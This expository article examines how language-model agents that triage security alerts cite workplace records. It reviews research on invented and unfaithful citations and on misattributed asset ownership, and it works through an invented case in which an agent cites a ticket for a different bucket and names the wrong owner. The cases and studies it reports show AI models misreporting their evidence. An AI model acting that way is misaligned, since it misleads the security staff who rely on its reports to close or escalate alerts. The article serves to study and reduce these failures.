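# Invented evidence and wrong owners in language-model security decisions

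## How a language model gathers workplace records to justify a security decision

Security teams monitor an organisation's computer systems for signs of attack and exploitable weaknesses. Their monitoring software produces more warnings than people can examine, so since 2025 several companies have had a language model examine them first. The model searches the organisation's own *records* and recommends closing the warning or acting on it. A record is one retrievable item in a workplace system, such as a chat message, ticket, wiki page, email or meeting transcript. The model may cite a record that does not exist or that concerns a different machine, name a person who is not responsible for the matter, or rely on an outdated page, and these errors can be hard to see from the final summary. Few researchers have measured them on workplace records, and most measurements come from security logs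 or other fields.

### Alerts, findings and triage

The work starts with one of two kinds of warning. An *alert* concerns activity, such as a login from an unusual country or a program running a suspicious command. A *vulnerability finding* concerns a condition, such as an unpatched server or a set of files that anyone on the internet can download. Security tools often mix the two in one queue, and many teams call both alerts.

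The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an alert in its glossary, *Explore Terms*, as a notification of a specific attack. In practice, most alerts do not identify an attack. At the AI company Writer, cloud monitoring tools produced thousands of alerts, of which about 100 required action. Popper (2026), in *Cerebro*, puts the useful share at roughly 2%.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes events, adverse events and incidents. An *event* is any observable occurrence that involves a computing asset, such as a login attempt. An *adverse event* is an event with a negative consequence, whatever its cause. An *incident* endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems without lawful authority,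 or breaks the law or a security policy. An occurrence that is about to do any of these is also an incident. Determining whether an adverse event is an incident often takes more analysis, because an anomaly can have an innocent cause.

*Triage* is the first decision about an alert or finding, which is whether to dismiss it or escalate it for further work. The label that triage assigns, such as false positive or malicious, is the *disposition*. *HESP* (2026), a paper on language models that triage alerts, separates this task from a full attack investigation, which reconstructs everything the attacker did. Triage produces a single verdict on what caused the alert, with the evidence for it. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) points out that nobody may ever look at a closed alert again, so a wrong dismissal lets a real attack continue unseen. A needless escalation takes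 up analysts' time and adds to the overload that triage is meant to reduce.

*Remediation* is the change that removes a security problem, such as a patch or a withdrawn permission, but organisations have other options. NIST's *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (2022) lists four responses to a vulnerability: accept the risk, mitigate it (by patching, or by putting a firewall in front of the weak machine), transfer part of it to an insurer or supplier, or avoid it by removing the software. A patch may have to wait because the supplier has not released it yet or because the business allows only one restart a month. Installing a patch can also break things, so the guide recommends that teams coordinate the change with the business units concerned. It also recommends that they confirm the patch took effect and keep checking that nobody has removed it.

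### What the logs leave open

Logs record what systems did. They seldom record why, or whether anyone with authority agreed to it.

*HESP* gives the example of an alert for a jump in failed logins and web errors. The pattern looks like credential stuffing, in which an attacker tries stolen passwords in bulk. It could also come from SQL-injection probing (attempts to slip database commands into a web form), an authorised vulnerability scan, a harmless health check that the detector misread, or an administration panel that someone exposed to the public network. A threat-intelligence lookup on the busiest source address may return "malicious", but three of these causes would produce that result, so it does little to identify the right one. One query of the panel's configuration can confirm or rule out the exposed panel, provided the investigator still has that explanation in mind.

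The authorised scan is a harder case because the scanner really did send hostile-looking traffic. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* uses the term *benign trigger* for an alert in which the rule matched correctly but the activity was legitimate. A log may show the scanner's address, but the analyst still has to learn that a colleague ordered the scan. According to the paper, only a check of local context can justify dismissing such an alert.

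Popper illustrates the same difficulty with a storage bucket, a container for files at a cloud provider. At 3 a.m. an alert reports that a bucket that appears to hold database backups is open to the public. The on-call analyst confirms the public setting, searches Slack for an owner without getting a clear answer, cannot tell from the labels whether the bucket belongs to production, and finds access logs for only the last seven days. The analyst escalates to the security lead, who spends another hour on it. After three hours in total, they find that the bucket is in an old development account, holds synthetic test data, and can be reached only through a private network connection.

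Cases like this send an investigator, human or software, to workplace records with three questions.

A language model can check workplace records for signs that somebody planned the activity behind an alert. Maintenance, migrations and security tests leave alarming log entries, and staff often mention this work beforehand in chat or a change ticket. If the alert's time and target match the announcement, the alert probably has an innocent explanation.

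Another question is whether the organisation has accepted the risk. Accepting a risk doesn't have to change the system, so a scanner can report a bucket that someone left open on purpose in the same way as one that everyone forgot. To tell them apart, the investigator has to find where someone recorded the decision to leave the bucket open.

Someone also has to confirm the explanation, carry out the remediation or take responsibility for leaving things as they are. NIST counts system owners, data owners and business process owners among the people with a stake in an affected asset, and suggests in its patching guide that inventories track which party administers an asset and who its primary users are. Several people could therefore fairly be called the "owner" of one bucket. An organisation can reduce the confusion by designating a *system of record*, the system it treats as authoritative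 for a given fact, such as its staff directory, but in practice that system may be incomplete. Popper lists missing tags and stale ownership data among the reasons Writer stopped fully trusting its own map of its infrastructure.

### One run, from alert to action

An *agent* is a language model that chooses and runs software tools in a loop until it reaches an answer or takes an action. In *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026) describe the loop as planning, acting, reflecting and improving, and contrast it with a generative model that returns one response per prompt. An agent decides what else to look for when it has too little evidence. Older automation could also gather context, but it followed a fixed pipeline, and *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* notes that such a pipeline does not make that decision.

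A language model gets records from a ticketing system or chat archive indirectly, by writing requests in an agreed format, such as a request to search the chat for certain words or return the owner field for a storage bucket. A program around the model carries out each request and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. A request together with its result is a *tool call*, and the stored log of an agent's tool calls is the *trace*.

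Cerebro, the open-source triage system that Popper's article describes, begins a run by rewriting each incoming alert into a common form, with fields for the affected resource, type of issue, reported severity and time of discovery. It does this because different scanners describe the same problem in different terms. It also merges duplicates, because a single public bucket can set off four alerts from tools that separately check its policy, access list, contents and encryption.

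The agent then searches for evidence. Cerebro's agent chooses tools based on the type of finding and the evidence still missing, because running every tool on every finding would be slow and expensive. *HESP* explains that queries differ in the resources they use and in how well they separate one explanation from another, so their order largely determines how long a case takes. The investigator must also judge when to stop. The wording of a query matters too, because the agent can't use a record in the rest of the run if no query returns it.

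The agent then reads the results, which arrive as text, often in fragments such as a message with its sender and time, a ticket's title and status, or a few lines from a long wiki page. One record may lead to another, as when a message mentions a ticket number and the agent looks up the ticket. Each of these lookups is another tool call.

The agent writes a summary from this material. A *claim* is any statement in the summary that a reader could check by itself. For example, the claim "Finance approved this access for the audit" might rest on a chat message about the audit and a ticket about the access. *Cross-tool evidence* is a set of records from several separate systems that the agent combines to support one conclusion.

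After the summary, Cerebro's agent chooses one of three dispositions (resolve now, open a ticket, or defer) and must list its evidence, naming the tool that supplied each item. Writer's engineers added the evidence requirement because their first version, which gave the model findings and told it to triage them, returned confident, plausible answers that were often wrong. They then barred the agent from choosing "resolve now" without confirmed exposure, "defer" without confirmed mitigation, or "ticket" without an identified owner. If the agent cannot gather the information these rules require, it must pass the case to a person.

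In the last step, software opens a ticket, pages the on-call engineer or closes the alert. Cerebro first runs fixed checks outside the model, including whether the named owner still exists in the organisation and whether there is a known exception or accepted risk. Companies differ in how much they leave to the software. Slack's *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents* describes agents that query data sources through tool calls while staff supervise. *Scaling Security in the Age of AI, Part 2* (Shaffer, 2026) reports that the agent at TRM Labs closes 17% of incoming security alerts by itself.

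In Popper's 3 a.m. example, Cerebro's agent finishes in 90 seconds. It gets the owner from the cloud inventory, establishes that the network blocks outside access despite the public setting, finds no public downloads in 90 days, and recommends a low-priority ticket. The example is an illustration rather than a measurement, and the comparison somewhat favors the agent because it had 90 days of logs while the human analyst had seven. All of the agent's evidence came from infrastructure tools, and none of the seven tools Popper lists reads chat, wikis or email.

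### Anthropic's CLUE

The fullest public account of an agent that does read such material is *How Anthropic's cybersecurity team built a threat detection platform with Claude Code* (May 2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The platform is called CLUE, for "Claude Looks Up Evidence". Jackie Bow, who leads the team that built it, had long wanted a tool that could use the Slack conversations, internal documents and institutional knowledge that show whether an alert is a threat or noise.

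CLUE Triage, one of CLUE's two parts, handles every incoming alert before a human analyst sees it. Claude looks for context in Slack messages, internal documentation, code repositories and data warehouses, then assigns the alert one of four dispositions: false positive, true positive, malicious or expected behaviour. It also gives each alert a confidence score, which analysts use to decide which alerts to review first. Anthropic does not define the dispositions or explain how the system produces the score, though "expected behaviour" appears to mean much the same as the benign trigger.

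According to the post, Claude can, for example, check Slack for a discussion of planned maintenance, query the data warehouse to see what normal activity looks like, and examine a code repository to work out what a service does. The Slack check directly addresses whether the activity was planned, and it depends on what colleagues happened to write to one another.

CLUE Investigate answers analysts' questions in ordinary language, such as a request for all failed logins to a system over the past day. A coordinating agent directs several sub-agents to run database queries in parallel, then combines their findings into a summary. Anthropic says this takes three to four minutes, while manual correlation took hours. In one demonstration, the team asked whether three contractors had opened documents in the previous two months that they should not have seen. Bow estimates that checking this by hand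 would take at least half a day. CLUE finished in minutes and listed every query it had run.

An average investigation uses 25 tool calls and nearly 11 queries. Anthropic counted about 27,000 tool calls and 12,000 queries over 30 days, which implies roughly 1,100 investigations, or 36 a day. The company estimates that people would have needed 1,870 hours for the same work, about 1.7 hours per investigation. With that many investigations, nobody is likely to reread every record behind every summary, although the team stores the transcripts and can audit any of them.

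The most relevant result for triage is the drop in false positives, which Anthropic says fell from roughly one in three alerts before CLUE Triage to 7%. These are the company's own figures, from a post that also promotes its products. The drop means analysts see fewer false alarms, but it doesn't show how many real attacks CLUE may have labelled as expected behaviour. A system that dismissed too many alerts could show the same improvement. Anthropic's starting rate is also hard to compare with other companies' rates. Writer found that about 98% of its alerts required no action, so the two firms must have had very different alert queues or counted different things.

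Anthropic acknowledges in the post that it is more difficult to put a number on CLUE's accuracy than on its speed. Staff check the dispositions that CLUE assigns and keep a record of the ones they disagree with, but they are still working out how to measure how often Claude catches something that an analyst would have missed, and how often the reverse happens. Measurement is harder because CLUE may investigate the same alert differently on different days. Anthropic regards this variation as a strength, because a second path sometimes turns up what the first one missed, but it also means that one transcript shows only one of the investigations that the alert could have received.

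### The billing-export case

The following case is invented, along with the company, the people and the records in it.

A scanner reports that the storage bucket billing-export-02 is public. The company's triage agent has to decide whether the alert matters, who must deal with it and whether the team can close it. It searches chat, tickets, the wiki, email and meeting transcripts, and finds five records. Payments and Data Platform are two of the company's teams.

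| Record | Content |
|---|---|
| Chat message from Priya | "the export bucket stays open for the auditors until Friday" |
| Ticket SEC-412 | Accepts the risk for billing-export-01 |
| Wiki page | Names Payments as the owner; its author wrote it before a reorganisation gave the bucket to Data Platform |
| Email | Quotes the wiki page |
| Meeting transcript | "Speaker 3" says "I'll take the export bucket" |

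The agent reports: "Owned by Payments (Priya). Public access approved under SEC-412. Close the alert."

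## When a cited record supports a claim, and how support is invented

The agent's report on billing-export-02 cites a real ticket, but SEC-412 covers billing-export-01, so it gives no reason to close the alert.

A cited record supports a claim well enough to act on only if six conditions hold:

1. The record exists.
2. The agent retrieved it during this run.
3. Its content matches the claim.
4. It concerns the same object as the claim.
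5. It comes from the person the agent names.
6. It still holds.

The *provenance* of a claim is the record it comes from, including who wrote that record and when. *Hallucinated provenance* is a stated source that does not exist, that the agent never retrieved, or that does not contain what the agent claims. This includes a record about a different object, because it contains nothing about the object in question. Mistakes about people and time have other causes, such as a transcript that does not identify "Speaker 3" or a wiki page that a reorganisation has made out of date.

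A lookup in the ticketing system confirms that SEC-412 exists. A failed lookup would have been harder to interpret. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, checked thousands of citations that language models had attached to biomedical answers, and the first count of invented citations was more than ten times too high. The database had refused some requests because they came too quickly, and the checking program treated each refusal as a missing record. A checker without permission to open a ticket could make the same mistake.

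The agent also retrieved SEC-412 during this run. The trace can confirm this, because the ticket number must appear in a tool result, not only in the agent's own text. How much of the ticket the agent retrieved also matters. If a search returned only the title and status, the agent has not read the terms on which somebody accepted the risk.

It is less clear whether the ticket's content matches the claim. The agent wrote "Public access approved", while the ticket records that a risk was accepted. These mean the same thing only if the risk was public access, and a reader has to open the ticket to find out.

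SEC-412 clearly fails the same-object test because it names a different bucket. The agent's sentence omits the bucket's name, so anyone who reads only the summary can't see the mismatch. If the agent had written "Public access to billing-export-02 approved under SEC-412", a simple program could have compared the name with the one in the ticket.

### Truth, support and reliance

A claim may be true, its citation may support it, and the model may have relied on the cited record to produce it. Each of these can occur without the other two. In most research on citations, "support" means only that the cited text backs the claim, whether or not the text is right.

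Suppose the agent writes that Data Platform owns billing-export-02 and cites SEC-412. The claim is true, because the reorganisation gave that team the bucket. But if the ticket doesn't mention Data Platform and the model guessed, the ticket doesn't support the claim, and the model didn't base the claim on it.

Suppose the agent writes that Payments owns the bucket and cites the email. The email supports the claim because it quotes a wiki page that names Payments, but the claim is false. If the agent took the name from the wiki page and added the email afterwards, it also cited a source it didn't rely on.

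The sentence about SEC-412 can illustrate reliance without support. Even if the model read the ticket and based its conclusion on it, the ticket doesn't support that conclusion. If nobody accepted the risk for billing-export-02, the conclusion is also false.

An analyst can check whether a claim is true by asking the team, and whether the cited record supports it by opening the record. It is harder to check whether the model relied on the record, because the finished text looks the same either way. This matters to a security team because a reviewer can't learn from the citation how the agent reached its decision if the model guessed and then found a record that happened to agree. The next time it guesses, there may be no record that supports the guess, and the agent may cite a record anyway.

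### Correct and faithful citations

The terms for this distinction come from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024). In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents and places them in the model's prompt before the model answers. A citation is *correct* if the cited document supports the statement. A correct citation is also *faithful* if the document was retrieved and had a causal effect on the statement.

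Their main concern was *post-rationalisation*, in which a model answers from what it learned in training and then looks for a document that matches the answer. For example, a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany might cite a page that states this, without having used the page to produce its answer. It might also cite a page about Berlin's nightlife, because the word "Berlin" appears there.

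To test for this, the researchers had Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to give cited answers, answer questions using Wikipedia passages. They took short phrases that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and pasted them without context into other documents. Then they asked the questions again. When the phrases were pasted into random documents, the model cited 12% of them. It cited 57% of the doctored documents that it had earlier judged relevant but not cited, and 55% of those that it had earlier cited for something else.

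The abstract describes the result as a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations". That wording is too broad, because the model cited 57% of one kind of doctored document. The experiment shows that a matching phrase is often enough for this model to cite a document. It doesn't show how many of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, came closer to measuring an ordinary rate. They took answers containing a number that also appeared in the retrieved passages, usually a date, replaced that number throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false number, it had used the passages; if it repeated the original, it had answered from memory. Across six open models with up to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers they could classify came from memory. In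 the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still carried a citation, about the same share as answers from the passages.

The rate of answers from memory depends on how implausible the false date is. For one model it was 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by two to five years, 8.2% at their usual distance of 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. The measured rate may therefore partly reflect models rejecting absurd dates. Of the same model's 35 answers from memory, 29 concerned facts it could produce without any passages. No public model is likely to have learned who owns billing-export-02, so this failure is probably rarer for private facts than for general ones, such as what a well-known vulnerability does.

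Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect answers from memory with an automatic support check, a smaller model that classifies whether one text implies another. It did no better than chance. They attribute this to how models choose citations: a model that answers from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer, so the check passes. That is a problem in ordinary use, but it can't fully explain this result, because the researchers had removed the original number from the passages. The cited passage therefore contradicted the claim, and the checker missed this. For one model, it gave higher average support scores to answers from memory than to answers from the passages. A checker that misses a changed date might also miss the one-digit difference between billing-export-01 and billing-export-02.

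Researchers can also test which documents a model relied on by removing them. In one case described in *ProvenAI* (2026), a model was asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It answered correctly and cited exactly the right documents. The researchers then removed each of the ten retrieved documents in turn. Removing one of the cited documents had little effect, but removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a perfect set of citations may be a poor guide to what influenced the output.

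### Citation recall and citation precision

Most audits leave reliance aside and measure support, using two ratios:

- *Citation recall* is the number of claims that their citations fully support, divided by the number of claims that need a citation.
- *Citation precision* is the number of citations that bear on their claim, divided by the number of citations.

Suppose the billing-export agent had written a longer report with five claims.

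| Claim | Cited records | Fully supported? | Citations that bear on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| billing-export-02 is open to the public | Scanner finding | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Payments owns billing-export-02 | Wiki page, email | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Somebody approved public access to billing-export-02 | SEC-412 | No | 0 of 1 |
| billing-export-02 must stay open until Friday | Priya's chat message | No | 1 of 1 |
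| billing-export-02 holds no customer data | None | No | None cited |

Priya's message is relevant to the claim it's cited for but doesn't fully support it, because she wrote "the export bucket" and the company has at least two export buckets. Citations fully support two of the five claims, so recall is 2/5, or 40%. Four of the five citations are relevant to their claims, so precision is 4/5, or 80%.

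Both figures depend on how strict the judge is. A lenient judge might accept SEC-412 as relevant because it concerns a billing-export bucket, which would raise precision to 100%. The claim about Payments counts as supported even though it is false. Both ratios also weight every claim equally, although a false approval could close the alert while a wrong remark about Friday might do little harm.

### Error rates in research agents

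Most available audits cover *deep research agents*, which search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations. These agents gather evidence much as a triage agent does, but from public pages. The other main source of figures is biomedical literature. Neither source can substitute for audits of a company's chat and tickets, where records are shorter, more private and often about things with similar names.

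The simplest audit is to check whether the cited source exists. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tried to load the web addresses cited by ten systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and counted an address as invented if the archive had no copy. By this measure, the systems invented 3% to 13% of their addresses. The archive is incomplete, so some of these may have been real pages.

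Two of the ten systems were deep research agents, and together they invented 10.7% of the addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with simpler search. Google's agent accounts for the gap because it invented 13.3%. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than most of the simpler systems, so a longer search doesn't by itself lead to more invented sources. All ten systems date from 2025 or earlier.

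Invented sources were much rarer in Jeong's audit, where three open models searched biomedical databases through ten tools. Only 0.7% of the models' 4,863 citations pointed to records that did not exist. Jeong then had a language model compare each real record's title and abstract with the claim, and it found no support in 15.9% of cases. In one case, a model reported a vaccine efficacy of about 91%, which was roughly right, and named the correct trial, but the identifier it cited belonged to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. A second judge model found no support in 10.6% of cases, and a small check by people without medical expertise flagged fewer still. Jeong therefore treats 15.9% as an estimate that depends on the judge.

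Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, found that models' citations were more likely to lead to a real, relevant page than to one that supported the claim. They gave 14 models a search tool and a set of research questions, then checked whether each cited link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the specific facts. For the eleven commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of citations passed the fact check, depending on the model.

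Part of that gap may come from the method. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the researchers applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, so a model could fail on a sentence the citation wasn't meant to cover. The judge was also a language model, though people reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgements to calibrate it.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, measured citation recall in three open-source research systems and found 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. The sample was only 20 research tasks, and TrajectoryKit ran on a much smaller model than the main agents of the other two.

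These percentages have different denominators, so averaging them would be misleading. But they all show that cited sources exist much more often than they support the claim. A security team that only checks whether each cited ticket exists would probably miss most of the errors, including the one in the billing-export case.

### Where invented provenance comes from

A language model writes a ticket number as it writes any other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next fragment. Unless a program copies the number from the tool result into the report, the two may not match. Jeong found signs of this in one of the three models, GLM-5.1. About 15% of its identifiers did not exist, and most of these were clinical-trial numbers that the model wrote "based on training knowledge".

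Rao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in four OpenAI models, where none of the dead addresses had an archived copy. If the models had taken their addresses from search results, some of the dead ones should have been real pages that had since disappeared. The researchers suggest that agents may also combine parts of several real addresses into a new one, but they could not inspect the commercial systems to check. In one example from *ReportBench*, a 2025 test of research agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a system for counting bus passengers from video and linked to a page that does not exist.

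All of this evidence is observational, because neither audit ran an experiment comparing an agent that writes its own identifiers with an otherwise identical agent whose identifiers are copied by a program. Invented ticket numbers may be harder to notice than invented web addresses. Organisations usually number tickets in sequence, so an invented SEC number may well belong to a real ticket about something else.

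A model could also invent evidence when a search times out, lacks permission or returns nothing, by writing its summary as though the result had arrived. This is plausible, but the citation audits don't isolate it. The nearest result is Jeong's finding that agents sometimes stop using their tools, which is a different problem from inventing a tool's results. On a harder set of questions, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4 made no tool calls in 65% and 62% of cases, respectively, and either declined to answer or relied on memory.

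There is better evidence that sources disappear when agents summarise for one another. Hirsch and colleagues studied systems in which some agents search, others write notes from the results, and a main agent, the orchestrator, assembles the final report. The researchers compared sampled sentences with the material that the agent writing them had received, which let them tell whether the agent had made something up, used material that arrived without a source, or dropped a source it had been given.

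In AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. About 30% of its errors were unsupported statements, and the rest were citation errors. MS-Agent sometimes cited the internal numbers of another agent's notes, which readers can't trace to a source. The researchers also found claims that a searching agent had made up and later agents had repeated accurately. Each hand-off then looks correct, so readers can find the error only by comparing the claim with the original page. A language model made all these classifications, and it agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences.

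The team then changed AI-Q to test whether intermediate summaries damage citations. When the orchestrator received short extracts from the original pages instead of another agent's notes, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. An instruction not to use uncited information had a similar effect on recall. The standard errors on recall are three to four points, so the true gain could be smaller, but its direction is consistent with the explanation. The same losses could occur between the agents in Anthropic's CLUE.

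The experiment gives less information about lost qualifiers. A summary that shortens "stays open for the auditors until Friday" to "stays open for the auditors" keeps the source but drops the crucial end date. Hirsch and colleagues count any sentence only partly supported by its inputs as a hallucination, so their figures don't separate dropped conditions from invented facts.

In the SEC-412 error, the agent treated two buckets as one, and a natural explanation is that it merged similar records. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models mix up facts from different sources when they have many to combine. When they raised the maximum number of tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that passed the fact check fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, although the links still worked and the cited sources were still on topic.

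In that experiment, citations got worse with more searching, but this doesn't show that merging was the cause, since a model with more material may also write longer reports or make more difficult claims. Hirsch and colleagues found that an agent that summarised all the pages from a search together made mistakes in 62% of sampled sentences, while agents in the other two systems, which summarised one page at a time, made mistakes in 0.9% and 14.9%. The systems used different models, so this comparison doesn't show that merging caused the mistakes either.

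Experiments most clearly support the last explanation, that a model reaches its conclusion first and attaches a citation afterwards. The tests by Wallat and colleagues with doctored documents and by Abbas and colleagues with altered dates both point to it. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for the mechanism inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked it simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which ones changed how likely the model was to add a citation.

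Much of the effect came from parts of the model that respond when the same name appears in both the question and the document. The model's internal state as it produced the answer was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the decision to cite can run alongside answering without depending on it. Strengthening the parts they had identified restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely affected the answers.

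The finding comes from one small model tested on one-sentence documents, and larger models may work differently. If they also cite by matching names, workplace records will be hard for them to cite correctly, because companies give related things nearly identical names, such as billing-export-01 and billing-export-02. The experiment did not include names this similar.

### Evidence from security work

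Figures for security tasks are harder to find than figures for web research. *Hallucinations at the Firewall* (Woo, 2026) describes planned tests for several errors in vulnerability assessment and malware analysis, including invented CVE identifiers (the catalogue numbers of publicly known vulnerabilities), wrong severity ratings and fictional malware behaviour. It gives no results. Slack has published scores for 170,000 findings by its security agents, but a second model assigned those scores.

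In the abstract of a conference talk, Thomson (2026), a practitioner, lists ways AI tools fail during a live breach. They invent timestamps, lose chains of evidence and invent indicators of compromise, which are traces such as a file fingerprint or network address that suggest an intrusion. They also tend to stick with their first hypothesis, which could lead an agent to look for records that fit a conclusion it has already reached.

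Thomson worked on T-Mobile's incident response team during the intrusion known as Salt Typhoon and has since helped build AI tools for the same kind of work at Spacewalk.ai. Thomson therefore has both direct experience and a commercial interest, and the abstract offers only testimony, without counts or individual cases. Invented timestamps would be especially dangerous in triage, because a time that is wrong by an hour could place an attacker's login inside a planned maintenance window.

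## Wrong owners and wrong speakers

*Misattributed ownership* means naming the wrong person or team as responsible for an asset, task, statement or approval. In the billing-export case, the agent reported the bucket as "Owned by Payments (Priya)", which got both the team and the person wrong. Payments no longer owns the bucket, and none of the five records lists Priya as a member of that team. Both have a real connection to the bucket, which makes the mistake hard to spot.

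### Five roles behind one word

ProjectDiscovery, a security company, sells an agent called Neo that looks for the owners of vulnerabilities. One example in its documentation is a SQL-injection flaw in an invoice endpoint (an address where a service accepts requests). Suppose these invented people are connected with that endpoint.

| Role | Who fills it | Decision that needs this role |
|---|---|---|
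| Author of the code | Tomasz, who wrote the query three years ago and then changed teams | Whether the odd-looking query has a purpose that a fix must preserve |
| Current maintainer | Ines, who reviews and merges changes to the file | Whether a proposed patch is correct |
| On-call engineer | Farid, who answers urgent pages this week | Whether to block the endpoint tonight if an attacker is using the flaw |
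| Team that runs the service | Billing Operations | When to release the patch and who has time to do it |
| Person entitled to accept the risk | Ruth, the finance director | Whether the flaw may stay until the quarterly accounts are finished |

In a small company, one person might fill all five roles. Here, an agent that relies on the code's history will probably name Tomasz, and the ticket will wait until he passes it on. A mistake about Ruth's role could do more damage than this delay. If Farid writes "leave it until Monday", he may only mean that nobody needs to get up tonight, but an agent that takes him for "the owner" could record his message as the company's acceptance of the risk.

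Researchers at Facebook met the same ambiguity when they tried to assign an owner to everything in the company's software. *Ownership at Large* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) defines an owner as a set of people who take responsibility for an asset, and allows that set to differ by purpose, for example between code review and incident response. Who owns an endpoint therefore depends on what the owner has to do.

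### What each ownership signal shows

Few organisations keep a record that lists all five roles for every asset, so an agent has to work them out from traces of other activity.

Commit history lists every change to a piece of code, with its author and date. The command `git blame` shows who last changed each line. These records are good evidence of who made an edit, but the edit may have been trivial, such as reformatting the whole file, and the editor may have left the company. Commit history also leaves out people who know the code but didn't write it. *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership* (Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which most of the developers who contributed to a module had only reviewed its changes.

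**CODEOWNERS files** list who must review changes to each part of a code repository. They come closest to declaring an owner, but they cover only review. The listed team may have no part in running the deployed service, and a storage bucket created by hand may not appear in any repository.

**Cloud tags** are short labels, such as "owner: payments", that staff attach to a resource. Seemplicity, which sells an agent for cleaning up tags, describes one platform using the label ProductOwner while another uses productowner. It also describes tags that are outdated or duplicated, or that have no clear purpose. In the organisation that Gilat and colleagues studied, nobody used the standard owner and team tags. The cloud provider's audit log can show who created a resource, but the creator is often an automated pipeline, and the researchers' copy of the log went back only 90 days.

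Ticket assignees are the people expected to do one piece of work. An assignee may have been covering for a colleague or taken the ticket only to pass it on.

Wiki pages often name an owner, which makes them attractive to an agent looking for a quick answer. But they show what the author believed at the last edit, and often nobody has the job of updating them after a reorganisation.

Chat mentions show that someone knew about the asset or had a question about it. Gilat and colleagues treat a mere mention as the weakest link between a person and a resource. Chat can still hold the best available evidence, because a message such as "Ines takes this over from today" may appear weeks before anybody edits the wiki.

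Several signals that agree are more convincing than one, unless they all repeat the same source. In the billing-export case, for example, the email repeats the wiki page.

### How ownership data decays

Ahlgren and colleagues worked with a few hundred types of asset, including many millions of source files and millions of database tables. They were mainly concerned that the recorded owner stays the same when the most suitable owner changes. People change jobs and managers reorganise teams while the asset keeps running as before.

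In one of Facebook's larger code repositories, around 100,000 files were added, deleted or changed every day. Among roughly 100,000 scheduled data pipelines, the company recorded about 10,000 changes of owner in four months. Some of those changes must have fixed old errors, because Facebook was running a campaign to correct its ownership data at the time. The second figure therefore shows how much correction one type of asset needed, even at a company with a team dedicated to the problem, but not how quickly ownership records become outdated.

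Facebook's system, Ownesty, suggests owners for an asset using logs of who has worked with it and records of which past suggestions people accepted or rejected. It can often narrow the candidates to between 3 and 100, which it then ranks. The researchers favour simple decision trees over more opaque models because a person has to understand a suggestion before accepting it. They give no accuracy figures.

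They also describe cases that no ranking can settle. The best candidate may have just left the company, or several people may be about equally suitable. People may reject ownership, delegate it or escalate disputes about it for reasons that don't appear in any log. "Nobody clearly owns this" is therefore sometimes the correct answer, and an agent that has to fill in an owner field can't give it.

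*Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) describes a production system that triages crashes in an Android app with tens of millions of daily users. A program looks up the crashing code in an index to find the owning team. If the lookup fails, the system sends the crash to a person instead of letting the language model guess a team. This handoff, together with a rule against drafting a ticket when no code change looks suspect, cut false-positive tickets from roughly 30% to 8%. Those are the developers' own figures, and they cover mistaken tickets of all kinds, so the effect on wrong-team tickets alone is unknown.

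### One documented procedure, step by step

Neo's documentation lists the steps Neo takes to find an owner for the invoice flaw but does not distinguish lookups, whose results anyone can verify, from inferences.

| Step | Inference? |
|---|---|
| Read the finding for the affected files, functions and endpoints | Yes, if the finding names only an endpoint, because Neo must work out which code serves it |
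| Run git blame on the vulnerable code | No |
| List the original authors and anyone who contributed in the last six months | No |
| Search for pull requests (proposed code changes) that modified the code | No |
| Search old tickets that mention the endpoint or feature | Yes: a ticket with the same words may concern different code |
| Read the CODEOWNERS file and the package's maintainer field | No, unless Neo takes a required reviewer for the person who must fix the flaw |
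| Calculate a confidence score from recent commits, lines changed, reviews and ticket assignments | Yes: past activity stands in for present responsibility |
| Assign the ticket in Jira, with the evidence attached | Yes: Neo treats the best candidate as the owner |
| Notify that person on Slack | No |

The ticket could go to Tomasz even if every lookup in this procedure returned accurate results. The confidence score determines who gets it, and that score measures how much somebody has worked on the code. ProjectDiscovery says the finding goes to whoever has "the most context to fix it" and not simply to whoever is on rotation. That rule is sensible for finding someone to write a patch, but it does not identify Ruth, who may never have opened the repository.

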